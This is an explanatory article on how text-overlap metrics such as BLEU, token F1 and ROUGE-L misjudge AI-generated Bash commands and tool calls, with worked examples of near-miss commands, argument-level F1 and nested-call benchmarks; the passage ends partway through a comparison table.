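# Why text-overlap scores such as BLEU and F1 misjudge generated commands and tool calls

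## What makes a command or tool call correct, and why it was scored as text

BLEU and F1 score text that an AI system has written by measuring how many words or symbols it shares with a stored answer. BLEU comes from machine translation, where two good translations of a sentence tend to share many words. Researchers have since used both scores on systems that write commands for a computer to run. Overlap is a less reliable measure there, because the user cares about what the command does to the files and hardly at all about its wording. Changing one character can reverse what a command does, and a command that shares almost nothing with the stored answer can still do the job.

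The *reference* is the stored answer, and the *candidate* is the command that the system under test produced. A *token* is one unit of text as the scoring program splits it, usually a word, a number or a symbol.

### The two tasks

A shell is a program that takes typed commands and has the operating system carry them out. Bash is the usual one on Linux. In an example from Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, a user wants a list of the files in the folder `/workspace` that were last opened more than an hour ago. The command is:

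`find /workspace -type f -amin +60`

*NL2Bash* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2018) breaks a command like this into utilities, flags and arguments. The utility is the program being run, here `find`, which searches folders. Flags start with a hyphen and adjust how the utility behaves. The flag `-type` filters by kind of file and `-amin` by minutes since the last access. Arguments are the values that the utility and its flags work on, so `/workspace` is the place to search, `f` means ordinary files and `+60` means more than sixty minutes. Changing the plus to a minus makes the command list files opened within the past hour, which the user wanted to leave out.

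The second task produces a tool call, a structured request by a model to run a named function. The standard example in OpenAI's *Function calling* guide is a user who asks about the weather in Paris. The developer has already given the model a list of functions it may use, with a description of each one's parameters. The model answers with a function name and a set of labelled values, which in simplified form look like this:

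`{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "Paris"}}`

The model only writes the call. The developer's application reads it, executes the function and sends the result back, and the model then writes its reply to the user.

The two tasks overlap more than they used to. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* page describes a ready-made bash tool, so a shell command can now be an argument in a tool call. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed six public agent systems in *QuoteBench* and found that some models reply with a bare shell program, while others put the command in a field of a structured call. Any problem with scoring shell commands therefore also affects tool calls that contain them.

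### Correctness and equivalence

*Functional correctness* means that a command or tool call does what the user asked when run, however it is written. Side effects count, but speed and memory use don't. For example, one task from Li and colleagues is to create a file containing awkward text, full of quotation marks and dollar signs. Their checker compares the finished file byte by byte with the expected result and also checks for files the command should not have made. Any command that produces the right end state passes.

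Two commands or calls are *functionally equivalent* if they have the same relevant effect for a given instruction. Westenfelder and colleagues give the request to print the disk usage of the current directory. One correct command, `du -s .`, prints a bare number, while another, `du -d 0 -h`, prints the size with a unit. These are equivalent for somebody who wants to know how full the folder is, but probably not for somebody who wants to use the number in a calculation.

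Westenfelder and colleagues write the outcome of running a command *b* in an environment *e* as *o* = *g*(*b*, *e*), which covers both what the command prints and the state it leaves the system in. An ideal judge is a function *m*(*t*, *o*, *o′*) of the task *t*, the reference command's outcome *o* and the candidate's outcome *o′*. It returns 1 if the two outcomes are equivalent for that task and 0 if they aren't, however the commands are worded. BLEU compares only the text of the two commands, *b* and *b′*, without access to the task, the environment or either outcome. It is therefore right only when how similar the texts are happens to reflect whether the outcomes are equivalent.

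Quite often they don't. Agarwal, Chakraborti and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition*, the report on a contest in translating English into Bash, take the request to list all the files under a folder, including those in its subfolders. Three commands do it:

```
tree /dirpath/
ls -R /dirpath/
find /dirpath -print
```

The three commands use different utilities and flags, and their text has little in common except the folder's name. `tree` draws an indented diagram, `ls -R` lists the contents of one folder at a time, and `find` prints one full path per line. By default, `find` also includes hidden files, whose names begin with a dot, while the other two leave them out. So even this textbook case of equivalence holds only if the user has no hidden files or doesn't care about them.

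Tool calls can vary in fewer ways than commands, since the function names are fixed and every value has a label, but the values can still differ. OpenAI's fuller version of the weather function describes the location parameter as a city and country. Whether "Paris" and "Paris, France" lead to the same result depends on the code behind `get_weather`, which the call doesn't show. The request can also leave out a value the call needs. Anthropic warns that a model asked for the weather with no place mentioned might fill in New York by itself. That call is well formed, runs and returns a real temperature, and it is wrong only if the user is somewhere else.

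### Why every metric is an approximation

No program can correctly determine, for every pair of commands, whether they are equivalent.

Suppose a checker could determine whether any two commands have the same effect. Let P be any program that only calculates and prints, such as one that searches for a number with a particular property and stops when it finds one. Command A runs P, discards its output, and then prints "done". Command B just prints "done". The two commands have the same effect if P eventually stops, but not if P runs forever, because then A never prints anything. The checker's result for A and B would therefore show whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P, so the checker cannot exist. The argument applies to Bash because Bash is Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation, and Lin and colleagues cite this as one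 reason their task is hard to score.

This result rules out a checker for *all* commands, but for narrower languages the question can have an exact answer. Lin and colleagues mention earlier work on regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. A program can convert each of two patterns into a minimal form, and the two forms are identical whenever the patterns match the same strings. Their own corpus also leaves out loops, functions and variables, so most of its commands are very different from program P. For everyday one-line commands the obstacle is practical, because a checker would need an exact model of what a hundred or so utilities do, under every flag, on every possible arrangement of files. Running both commands in a few test folders avoids the modelling and can reveal a difference, but in general it can't prove that there is none.

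In practice, every metric approximates correctness, so it can score a wrong output as right (a *false accept*) or a right output as wrong (a *false reject*).

Westenfelder and colleagues ran into a good candidate for a false accept while testing a small Llama model. The task was to remove all empty folders under `/system/temp`, and the reference was:

`find /system/temp -type d -empty -delete`

The model wrote:

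`find /system/temp -type d -empty -delete -print; rm -f /dev/null 2>&1`

The candidate contains the entire reference, in order, but then deletes `/dev/null`, a special file that Linux programs use to discard unwanted output. This corrupted the isolated copy of Linux in which the test was running. The minus sign in `-amin -60` is a less obvious example of the same problem. It creates a *near miss*, a wrong output that differs from a right one by very little text. A false reject occurs when the reference is `tree /dirpath/` and the system outputs `ls -R` instead.

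BLEU and F1 give a score between 0 and 1, so someone has to choose a cut-off before either can be used to accept or reject a command. Westenfelder and colleagues used 0.75 for BLEU. Many papers choose no cut-off and report the average score over a test set. This is arguably worse, because wrong commands that scored high and right commands that scored low offset each other in the average, and readers can't separate the two.

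Whether false accepts or false rejects do more harm depends on what the score is for. Participants in the NLC2CMD contest suggested to Agarwal and colleagues that a wrong command should be penalised more heavily if it changes the state of the machine. That seems right, because accepting a wrong command that deletes files can do more harm than accepting one that only lists them. Someone comparing two models may worry more about false rejects, because those can penalise a model just for writing commands differently from the people who wrote the references.

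### How a translation score came to grade commands

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM published BLEU in 2002 as a cheap substitute for human judges of machine translation. Roughly, a candidate translation scores higher the more runs of consecutive tokens it shares with a reference.

Turning English into Bash resembles turning English into French, and Westenfelder and colleagues still classify the task as machine translation. Lin and colleagues called it semantic parsing, which means mapping a sentence to a formal representation of its meaning. But they noted that one instruction has many correct commands and one command has many possible descriptions, a feature of translation data that older semantic parsing datasets mostly lacked. They also took their baseline models from neural translation. Other researchers had already applied BLEU to code-related translation by 2015, so it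 was easy to adopt the metric along with the models and the framing.

NL2Bash became the standard corpus for the task. Ten freelancers collected 12,609 pairs of an English sentence and a Bash command from forums, tutorials and course pages, and 9,305 pairs remained after filtering. The commands use 102 utilities and are short, averaging 7.7 tokens. Each instruction has an average of 1.09 different commands and a median of 1, although one has nine. BLEU can compare a candidate with several references at once, which gives it more chances to match a reference's wording, but NL2Bash usually provides only one.

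The alternatives the corpus does store can also fail to match the instruction exactly. One instruction asks for the `.java` files in the current directory tree that contain the pattern "TODO". Of the commands listed for it, one searches only the current folder, not its subfolders, and another ignores case. Two freelancers who checked 100 training pairs for Lin and colleagues found errors in 15, though most were due to a single misread token. Westenfelder and colleagues later reviewed 224 pairs that another benchmark had taken from the corpus and found 102 with a faulty instruction, command or test environment. These faults affect text scores because the reference is their only standard of correctness.

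For their main results, Lin and colleagues paid three programmers to judge the candidates and took the majority vote. They reported BLEU only in an appendix and warned that this kind of overlap is a poor measure of similarity of meaning in formal languages. BLEU still became common, at least for code in general. The table of benchmarks in the 2025 survey *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering* lists BLEU beside manual judgement for NL2Bash and as the only metric for CONCODE, a 2018 collection of Java functions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues described matching against a reference, either exactly or with a score like BLEU, as the predominant way to benchmark models that write code. They objected that no such match can account for all the programs that do the same thing as the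 reference.

Recent papers still score commands by text overlap, despite the objection to it. *Trust Your Memory* (2026) scores commands for smart-home devices by token F1 and by a version of BLEU that compares single tokens. In *Querying Structured Data Through Natural Language Using Language Models*, Hontan, Bunea and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to turn questions about travel times in the Basque Country into function calls with named arguments, and they defend BLEU as a rigorous proxy for correct syntax. On 100 questions asked in Basque, only 24% of the model's calls matched the reference exactly, yet the average BLEU was 0.81. In French the figures were 64% and 0.95. Some of the mismatched calls may have worked, since the exact-match test also failed a call if its parameters were in a different order, but neither exact match nor BLEU shows how many did.

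People keep using these scores because they cost almost nothing and don't require a machine to run the commands on. Lin and colleagues had seven baseline systems and found it too expensive to have people judge all of them on the full development set, so they had the programmers judge 100 examples and used BLEU for the rest. Checking behaviour automatically takes a different kind of work. Westenfelder and colleagues spent over 100 hours building and verifying a test set of 300 instructions with two commands each. Chen and colleagues had to build a sealed environment before they could safely run model-written code.

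Overlap scores were also attractive because they give partial credit. In 2018 the best system's first guess was fully correct on only 36% of the test instructions, and one baseline's was correct on 10% of the hand-judged sample. A pass-or-fail score treats a command with one bad filename the same as gibberish, whereas an overlap score distinguishes them. That distinction had some practical value, since Lin and colleagues report from an earlier user study that people could often use an incorrect command because they knew enough to fix the arguments themselves.

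When an agent runs its own commands, nobody has the chance to repair them first. Models have also improved. Li and colleagues measured success rates between 95.4% and 99.3% for six commercial models that wrote Bash directly, on tasks that mostly involve deliberately awkward quoting. Success rates that high leave far fewer half-right commands to give partial credit to.

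## How BLEU scores a command

A single command's BLEU score is simple enough to calculate by hand. The steps below follow the definition Papineni and colleagues published in 2002, with the usual settings.

### The calculation

The scoring program first splits the reference and the candidate into tokens, which for now are the strings separated by spaces. It then lists the candidate's *n-grams*, or runs of *n* consecutive tokens, for every *n* from 1 to 4. For example, the 2-grams of `find . -type f` are `find .`, `. -type` and `-type f`.

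For each *n*, the precision *p*ₙ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. BLEU clips the matches, counting an n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. If the reference contains `find` once, clipping lowers the 1-gram precision of the useless candidate `find find find find` from 4/4 to 1/4.

The program then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product. If any precision is zero, the whole score is zero.

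Precision alone would favour very short candidates, because a candidate with few tokens has few chances to be wrong. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the candidate's length *c* and the reference's length *r*, both in tokens. BP is 1 if *c* is greater than *r*, and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise. The full formula is:

BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Papers often write the geometric mean of the four precisions as exp(Σ *w*ₙ log *p*ₙ), as *TensorBLEU* (2025) does. The two are equal when each weight *w*ₙ is 1/4. Many papers multiply the result by 100.

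Suppose the reference is `find . -type f -mtime +7 -delete`, which has seven tokens, and the candidate stops after `find . -type f`. Every n-gram in the candidate is also in the reference, so all four precisions are 1 and only the brevity penalty lowers the score. The score is therefore e^(1 − 7/4), or about 0.47.

### Five ways to delete old files

That reference answers a request to delete the ordinary files under the current folder that were last modified more than seven days ago. The condition `-mtime +7` selects files by days since last modification, and `-delete` removes them.

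Suppose the system writes `-7` instead of `+7`. Its command deletes the files from the past week and keeps the old ones. Six of its seven tokens match. The wrong token is part of two of the six 2-grams, two of the five 3-grams and two of the four 4-grams, so the precisions are 6/7, 4/6, 3/5 and 2/4. Their product is about 0.171. The two commands are equally long, so BP is 1 and the BLEU score is the fourth root of that product, about 0.64.

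A correct alternative replaces `-delete` with `-exec rm -f {} +`, which passes the selected files to `rm` for deletion. This candidate has eleven tokens, and only the first six match. The five unmatched tokens lower the precisions to 6/11, 5/10, 4/9 and 3/8. BP is again 1, and BLEU is 0.46.

The same arithmetic gives these scores for five candidates:

| Candidate | Effect | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| `find . -type f -mtime -7 -delete` | deletes recent files, keeps old ones | 0.64 |
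| `find . -delete -type f -mtime +7` | deletes everything in the folder | 0.51 |
| `find . -type f -delete` | deletes every ordinary file, whatever its age | 0.47 |
| `find . -type f -mtime +7 -exec rm -f {} +` | correct | 0.46 |
| `find . -mtime +7 -type f -delete` | correct | 0 |

The second command is destructive because `find` works from left to right and reaches `-delete` before checking the type or age of anything. The last command only swaps the two conditions, which doesn't change the result. But none of its 3-grams occur in the reference, so *p*₃ is zero, which makes the score zero.

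All three wrong commands score higher than both correct ones, so any cut-off low enough to accept a correct command also accepts the three that delete the wrong files. The cut-off of 0.75 that Westenfelder and colleagues used would reject all five, producing two false rejects and no false accepts. The lack of false accepts depends on where the wrong token is and on how short these commands are, so the same cut-off may not be safe for other commands.

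### How length and position change the score

Take a reference of *L* tokens with no repeats, and replace one token with something that doesn't occur in the reference. Assume that there are at least three tokens on either side of it. The candidate has *L* − *n* + 1 n-grams of each size *n*, and the wrong token is part of *n* of them. That leaves *L* − 2*n* + 1 matches:

*p*ₙ = (*L* − 2*n* + 1) / (*L* − *n* + 1)

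When the four precisions are multiplied, most of the factors cancel:

BLEU = [(*L* − 5)(*L* − 7) / (*L*(*L* − 2))]^(1/4)

This gives 0.73 for 12 tokens and 0.76 for 13, so a candidate with one wrong token passes the 0.75 cut-off if it has at least 13 tokens, regardless of how that token changes the command's effect. The wrong token spoils 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 n-grams, an average of 2.5 for each size. In very long commands the score is therefore roughly 1 − 2.5/*L*, which approaches 1 as the command gets longer.

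A single wrong token at either end of a command affects only one n-gram of each size. The BLEU score is then [(*L* − 4)/*L*]^(1/4) for a command of *L* tokens, which is above 0.75 when *L* is six or more.

| Tokens in the command | BLEU, wrong token in the middle | BLEU, wrong token first or last |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 13 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
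| 30 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The median command in NL2Bash has seven tokens, according to Lin and colleagues. At that length, a command with one wrong token can score anywhere from 0 to 0.81, depending on the token's position. If the fourth token is wrong, the command scores zero because every 4-gram contains that token.

BLEU's penalty for an error has little to do with how serious the error is. Suppose the user only wanted to see a list of the old files, so the reference is `find . -type f -mtime +7 -print`. A candidate that ends in `-delete` instead scores 0.81, which passes the 0.75 cut-off, but it deletes every file the user asked to see. A wrong token lowers the score least when it is the first or last in the command. The first token is usually the name of the utility, so a command that runs the wrong program can score just as high.

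### Equal weights and loose order

Apart from this effect of position, BLEU gives every token the same weight. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) objected to this even for ordinary translation, because omitting a word that carries the meaning lowers the score no more than omitting "the". They also pointed out that an unmatched word could be replaced with any other unmatched word without changing the score.

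In the example with old files, replacing the wrong token `-7` with `+8` or `banana` would leave the score at 0.64. The command with `+8` is nearly right and keeps a few files a day too long, whereas `banana` makes `find` stop with an error and delete nothing. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2022) notes that CodeBLEU, a later variant for program code, gives keywords more weight.

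BLEU also constrains the order of tokens only inside each n-gram. To count the orders this allows, Callison-Burch and colleagues split the candidate wherever two neighbouring tokens don't form a 2-gram found in the reference. Shuffling the resulting blocks can't break any matching n-gram, so the score can't fall. A candidate with *k* tokens and *b* matching 2-grams has *k* − *b* blocks, which can go in (*k* − *b*)! orders. Their example, an 18-token translation with 10 matching 2-grams, has 8!, or 40,320, orders, most of them nonsense.

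Commands are shorter and have fewer possible orders, but a wrong order can do real damage. Suppose the reference copies a folder to a backup and then deletes the original:

`cp -r data backup && rm -r data`

Here are two candidates:

```
cp -r data backup ; rm -r data
rm -r data ; cp -r data backup
```

The first command does the same job as the reference as long as the copy succeeds. The `&&` in the reference runs the deletion only after a successful copy, while the semicolon runs it regardless. The second command deletes the folder before trying to copy it, so the data is lost. Both commands have n-gram precisions of 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5, which give a BLEU score of exactly 0.50.

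*Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?* (Tran, Tran and colleagues, 2019) applies the same argument to program code, using blocks that open, read and close a file. It also gives a case in which a real system for translating Java into C# split a single call in two, leaving half in a function's header and half in its body. The result doesn't compile, yet its BLEU score is 0.673.

The closer a command is to the reference, the fewer ways its parts can be reordered without lowering its BLEU score. An exact copy forms a single block, which leaves nothing to reorder. Better models should therefore produce fewer scrambled commands with respectable scores. This reasoning doesn't apply to near misses, which are close to the reference by definition.

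### Short commands and scoring settings

A command with fewer than four tokens has no 4-grams. One request in NL2Bash is to make the file `pretty-print` executable, and the reference is `chmod +x pretty-print`. One of Lin and colleagues' baseline systems produced exactly that. The output's 4-gram precision is 0/0. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) treats *p*₄ as zero in such cases, which makes the whole BLEU score zero.

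Researchers deal with zeros by *smoothing*, which means adjusting the counts so that no precision is exactly zero. Shi and colleagues list several methods in use. One adds 1 to the top and bottom of each fraction except the 1-gram precision, which gives the perfect `chmod` command a score of 1. Another adds 10⁻¹⁵ to the top and 10⁻⁹ to the bottom, mainly to avoid dividing by zero. That makes *p*₄ one millionth, so the same command scores 0.03.

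Smoothing doesn't correct the ranking of the five deletion commands. With add-one smoothing, their scores become 0.70, 0.61, 0.53, 0.51 and 0.37, in the same order as before. In the `chmod` task, a second baseline system misspelt the file name as `prety-printf`. Its command fails unless a file with that name exists, yet it scores 0.69 with add-one smoothing.

Papineni and colleagues mostly avoided the problem of zeros because they designed BLEU for a whole test set, or *corpus*. Corpus-level BLEU adds up the matches and the totals over all the candidates before calculating the four precisions, so one matching 4-gram anywhere is enough to keep *p*₄ above zero. Sentence-level BLEU scores each candidate separately, and papers that use it report the average. The two methods can give quite different results. Suppose a test set has two correct candidates, one that copies the seven-token reference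 exactly and one that swaps the two conditions. The sentence-level average is 0.50, while corpus-level BLEU is 0.66.

Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) note that BLEU was meant for large documents with several references each, though researchers commonly apply it to single sentences with one reference. A corpus-level score describes only the whole set, so researchers who want to know which commands worked have little choice but to score each one. Training can also require a score for each sentence, which the *TensorBLEU* software computes while a model is learning. If those sentences are commands, the training signal favours a wrong command that closely matches the reference over a correct one that is worded differently.

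BLEU scores also depend on how the text is split into tokens. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored the same translations using several common tokenisation methods, and the results differed by up to 1.8 points out of 100. That was more than the improvement many papers reported. Post's remedy was sacreBLEU, a program that does its own tokenising and prints its settings.

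The default tokeniser in sacreBLEU suits ordinary prose, but it can inflate scores on text that contains symbols. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) compared two sequences of labels for signs, such as `HAMBURG1*`, and reported a BLEU score of 25.6 with the default tokeniser and 10.2 without it. The tokeniser had made the asterisks and a dollar sign into separate tokens, and the asterisks then matched each other. Bash commands often contain both characters, because an asterisk stands for any file name and a dollar sign marks a variable.

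Hyphens have a similar effect. If a tokeniser separates every punctuation mark, so that `-mtime` becomes `-` and `mtime`, the score of the command with `-7` rises from 0.64 to 0.70, and the score of the correct command with `-exec` rises from 0.46 to 0.55. The command with `-7` then contains four hyphens and the reference three, so clipping leaves one of the command's hyphens unmatched.

In *Code to Comment "Translation"*, Gros, Sezhiyan and colleagues (2020) ran seven implementations of BLEU on the same 5,000 pairs of comments from Java code and got scores from 21.2 to 24.8. Shi and colleagues also found bugs, including software that could return a BLEU above 700%. So two papers' BLEU scores for commands are comparable only if both used the same test set, tokeniser, smoothing and level of averaging.

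### What extra references can fix

The standard remedy for an overlap score that rejects good answers is to add more reference answers. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) recommends several varied references for each response. BLEU supports this by counting an n-gram as a match if any reference contains it, up to the highest number of times it appears in a single reference. In the brevity penalty, *r* is the length of the reference closest in length to the candidate.

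Extra references raise scores even when the output stays the same. In Post's example, an English–Finnish translation system scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. For commands, an extra reference can remove a false reject. If the references for the deletion task include the `-exec` version, a candidate that uses it scores 1 instead of 0.46.

Scoring against several reference commands helps only with the versions somebody has written down, and one request can have many correct versions. A `find` command that deletes files matching two conditions can list those conditions in either order. On most Linux systems it can also include or omit the dot for the current directory, and there are at least four ways to do the deletion, which makes at least 16 correct commands for one easy request. For the NLC2CMD contest, Agarwal and colleagues had three programmers write commands for requests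 that users had typed into an earlier translation system. About 700 of these requests remained after filtering, and a majority of the annotated requests had more than one correct command. That is much better than NL2Bash, where most instructions have only one, but it probably still leaves out many correct commands.

Adding references can't lower the score of a near miss. A new reference can create matches but can't remove any, so none of the four precisions can fall. The brevity penalty can become harsher if the new reference is longer than the candidate and closer to it in length than the other references are. But the penalty is always 1 for a candidate exactly as long as one of the references, and substituting one token doesn't change the length. The command with `-7` therefore scores at least 0.64 however many correct commands the test set contains.

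It can even go up. `find` rounds a file's age down to whole days, so `-mtime +7` means eight days or more. Another way to write this is `! -mtime -8`, where the exclamation mark means "not". A careful annotator might add this second reference:

`find . -type f ! -mtime -8 -delete`

Suppose a system omits the exclamation mark and writes `find . -type f -mtime -8 -delete`, which deletes the recent files. This command scores 0.64 against the original reference alone. With both references, every token and 2-gram matches at least one of them, since `f -mtime` appears in one and `-mtime -8` in the other. The precisions are then 7/7, 6/6, 4/5 and 2/4. Adding a second correct reference has raised the wrong command's BLEU score to 0.80, above the 0.75 cut-off.

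Callison-Burch and colleagues warned about this kind of mixing in translation and noted that each added reference makes it more likely. Scoring the candidate against each reference separately and keeping the best score prevents it. The NLC2CMD contest also took the maximum, though with its own metric instead of BLEU. With separate BLEU scoring, the command without the exclamation mark goes back to 0.64, still higher than the 0.46 for the correct `-exec` command if nobody has added that one to the references.

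## How F1 scores arguments and sequences of tool calls

A tool call is already divided into a function name and labelled values, so researchers often score it with F1 instead of BLEU. F1 counts the items that the candidate and the reference share and ignores their order. An item can be a word, a function's name, a parameter's name, or a parameter with its value. Papers call the score "F1" whichever kind of item they count, although each version misses different mistakes.

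### Precision, recall and F1

*Precision* is the share of the candidate's items that also occur in the reference. *Recall* is the share of the reference's items that also occur in the candidate. If the candidate has *c* items, the reference has *r*, and *m* of them match, precision is *m*/*c* and recall is *m*/*r*. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*m* / (*c* + *r*)

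F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. Suppose the reference calls one function and the candidate calls all 100 that are available. The candidate's recall is 1 and its precision is 0.01. Their ordinary average is about 0.5, but F1 is about 0.02.

*Token F1* became popular through SQuAD, a 2016 Stanford dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Most of SQuAD's reference answers are names, dates or short phrases. An answer with one extra word deserves most of the credit, and word order rarely matters in answers that short. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) still uses token F1 for an agent's final answers, which it lowercases and splits at spaces before scoring.

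Order matters much more in a command. Among the commands for deleting old files, the one that deletes everything has a perfect token F1 of 1, because it differs from the reference only in the position of `-delete`. The correct `-exec` version scores 0.67, and the near miss with `-7` scores 0.86.

### Four versions of F1 on one bank transfer

Suppose a user asks to move 500 euros from a checking account to a savings account. Here are the reference and the candidate, in that order:

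```
transfer(source="checking", destination="savings", amount=500)
transfer(source="savings", destination="checking", amount=500)
```

The candidate moves the money in the wrong direction. Both calls contain the same tokens, so token F1 is 1. F1 over function names and F1 over parameter names are also 1, because both calls use `transfer` with the same parameter names. If F1 is computed over pairs of parameter name and value, only `amount=500` matches of the three pairs in each call, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1/3.

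The table also includes a second mistake, in which the model uses the right accounts but transfers 5,000 euros. For token F1, each name and each value counts as one token.

| Items compared | Accounts swapped | 5,000 instead of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Function names | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Parameter names | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Name–value pairs | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Pair F1 is the best of the four here, but a call that transfers ten times too much money still scores two thirds. If a call has *k* parameters and one value is wrong, pair F1 is (*k* − 1)/*k*. With ten parameters that is 0.9, whether the wrong value is the recipient's account number or a note on the bank statement.

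"Argument F1" can mean the measure in either of the last two rows. *NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024) counts parameter names. *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (Stürmer, Knack and colleagues, 2026) counts an argument as correct only if both its name and value match. A reader who doesn't check the definition could mistake a score that ignores values for one that includes them.

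F1 over function names comes in two versions. *ToolLIFT* (2026) compares the *set* of function names in the candidate with the set in the reference, so repeated calls count once. A model that makes the same transfer three times instead of once still scores 1. *T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) counts each repetition separately, which lowers that model's score to 0.5.

### Default values and date formats

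Pair F1 can also reject correct calls. Suppose a function for deleting files has an optional parameter, `permanent`. Its default value is false, which moves the file to the recycle bin. The reference leaves this parameter out:

`delete_file(path="notes.txt")`

A candidate that adds `permanent=false` does the same thing as the reference. But one of its two pairs is missing from the reference, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1, and F1 falls from 1 to 2/3. A candidate that adds `permanent=true` permanently deletes the file and also scores 2/3. A scoring program can fix this by filling in the default values in both the candidate and the reference before comparing them, as long as the function's description lists those defaults.

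Dates are harder to fix. If the reference books a table at a restaurant for `2026-12-05` and the candidate writes `5 December 2026`, the strings don't match and pair F1 is 0.5, the same score as for a candidate that books the wrong day. Whether the first candidate is right depends on the booking tool, which might accept both formats or only one. In *API-Bank*, a benchmark with 73 working tools, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found calls that failed because the model did not use the required date format. A tool might also accept `05/12/2026` but book the table for 12 May instead of 5 December.

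*UniToolCall* (2026) standardises values before comparing them, which can remove some of these false rejects. But a scoring program that accepts more formats than the tool does will produce false accepts, passing calls that the tool would reject. Avoiding both errors requires information about how each tool reads its input, which the reference text doesn't contain.

### ROUGE-L and the reply to the user

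After the tool returns its result, the model writes a reply to the user. API-Bank scores these replies with ROUGE-L, a measure from research on automatic summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, and uses its length as *m* in the F1 formula.

If the reference reply is "Your meeting is booked for Monday", the same sentence ending in "Tuesday" shares five of six words, in order, and scores 0.83. "Done, see you Monday" gives the correct day but shares only one word and scores 0.2.

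API-Bank tests the calls themselves differently, counting a call as correct if it makes the same database queries or changes as the reference and returns the same result. GPT-4 got 60% of its calls right and GPT-3.5 got 47%. The ROUGE-L scores for their replies reversed the order, with 0.39 for GPT-4 and 0.43 for GPT-3.5. A benchmark that used only ROUGE-L would therefore have ranked GPT-3.5 first, even though it got a smaller share of its calls right. GPT-4 may have written worse replies, or it may only have worded them less like the human annotators did, and the ROUGE-L score doesn't show which.

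### Why averages hide broken sequences

Many requests need several calls, and one wrong call can spoil the result. Suppose a request needs five calls and each is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Averaging over calls would give a score of 90%, although about four in ten requests would contain a mistake.

The average alone doesn't determine how many requests fail. Suppose 100 requests have five calls each and 50 of the 500 calls are wrong. The average is 90% whether the mistakes fill ten requests, leaving 90 fully correct, or fall in 50 different requests, leaving 50 fully correct.

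Some benchmarks therefore score the whole request. *PluginEval* (2026) counts a request as failed unless the model calls every required tool with correct arguments, so partly completed requests don't raise the score. UniToolCall reports both a strict score, which is zero if any call is wrong, and a flexible score, which gives credit for the share of correct calls. The flexible score can help a developer see how close a model came, but the strict score is probably more relevant to a user who wanted a flight and a hotel on the same dates.

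The F1 score also depends on how it is averaged. Stürmer and colleagues calculate F1 both for each generated function separately and for the pooled counts of all functions. Suppose one function has a single argument, which is wrong, and another has nine arguments, all correct. Averaging the two F1 scores gives 0.5, while pooling the arguments gives 0.9. The two methods gave nearly identical results in the study's data, but the difference between them depends on how evenly the mistakes are distributed.

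Errors in a real sequence are rarely independent, because later calls often use the results of earlier ones. In a small study by Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, each tool returned a number that determined which tool to call next. On six-step tasks, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters got 57% of its calls right when the researchers supplied the correct earlier results, but only 18% when it had to continue from its own results.

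Much of that drop is due to the scoring rule. The tools calculate with hidden constants, so a model that has a wrong number can't get back to the reference numbers. None of the 869 calls that followed an error matched the reference. Noorain and colleagues then rescored the same outputs, accepting any call that continued correctly from the number the model had. By that standard, an earlier error reduced the rate of correct calls by about 15% in one model and 32% in another, with wide margins of error. Under exact matching, a model that continues sensibly after a mistake scores no better than if it had got every later step wrong.

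The stricter scoring rule has some use, since the final result is wrong either way. But a developer might conclude from it that a model stops working correctly after its first error, when the model is mostly applying the right rule to the wrong number.

### NESTFUL

NESTFUL measures the gap between matching the reference calls and getting the right answer. Basu and colleagues built it from more than 1,800 requests that need *nested* calls, in which the output of one call is the input of another. Of these, 1,415 are mathematical word problems that take 5.1 calls on average, using a set of 40 tools. The other 446 use general Python functions and take 2.1 calls on average. All the functions can be run, and the researchers removed any sequence that didn't produce the stored answer.

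One problem asks for the radius of a circle that covers half of a square poster 3.4 feet wide. In simplified notation, the reference is:

```
a = square_area(3.4)
b = divide(a, 2)
c = divide(b, pi)
d = sqrt(c)
```

The answer is about 1.36 feet. NESTFUL scores a candidate with five measures:

- F1 over function names
- F1 over parameter names
- partial match, the share of calls that match the reference in both function and arguments
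- full match, which requires the entire sequence to be the same
- win rate, the share of requests for which every call runs and the final answer is right

Suppose one model swaps the arguments of the first division and writes `divide(2, a)`. It gets a radius of 0.23 feet. Another model divides by pi first and by 2 afterwards, which is just as correct as the reference. Applying the definitions to these two candidates gives:

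| Measure | Arguments swapped | Divisions in the other order |
|---|---|---|
| Function F1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parameter-name F1 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial match | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Full match | 0 | 0 |
| Right answer | no | yes |

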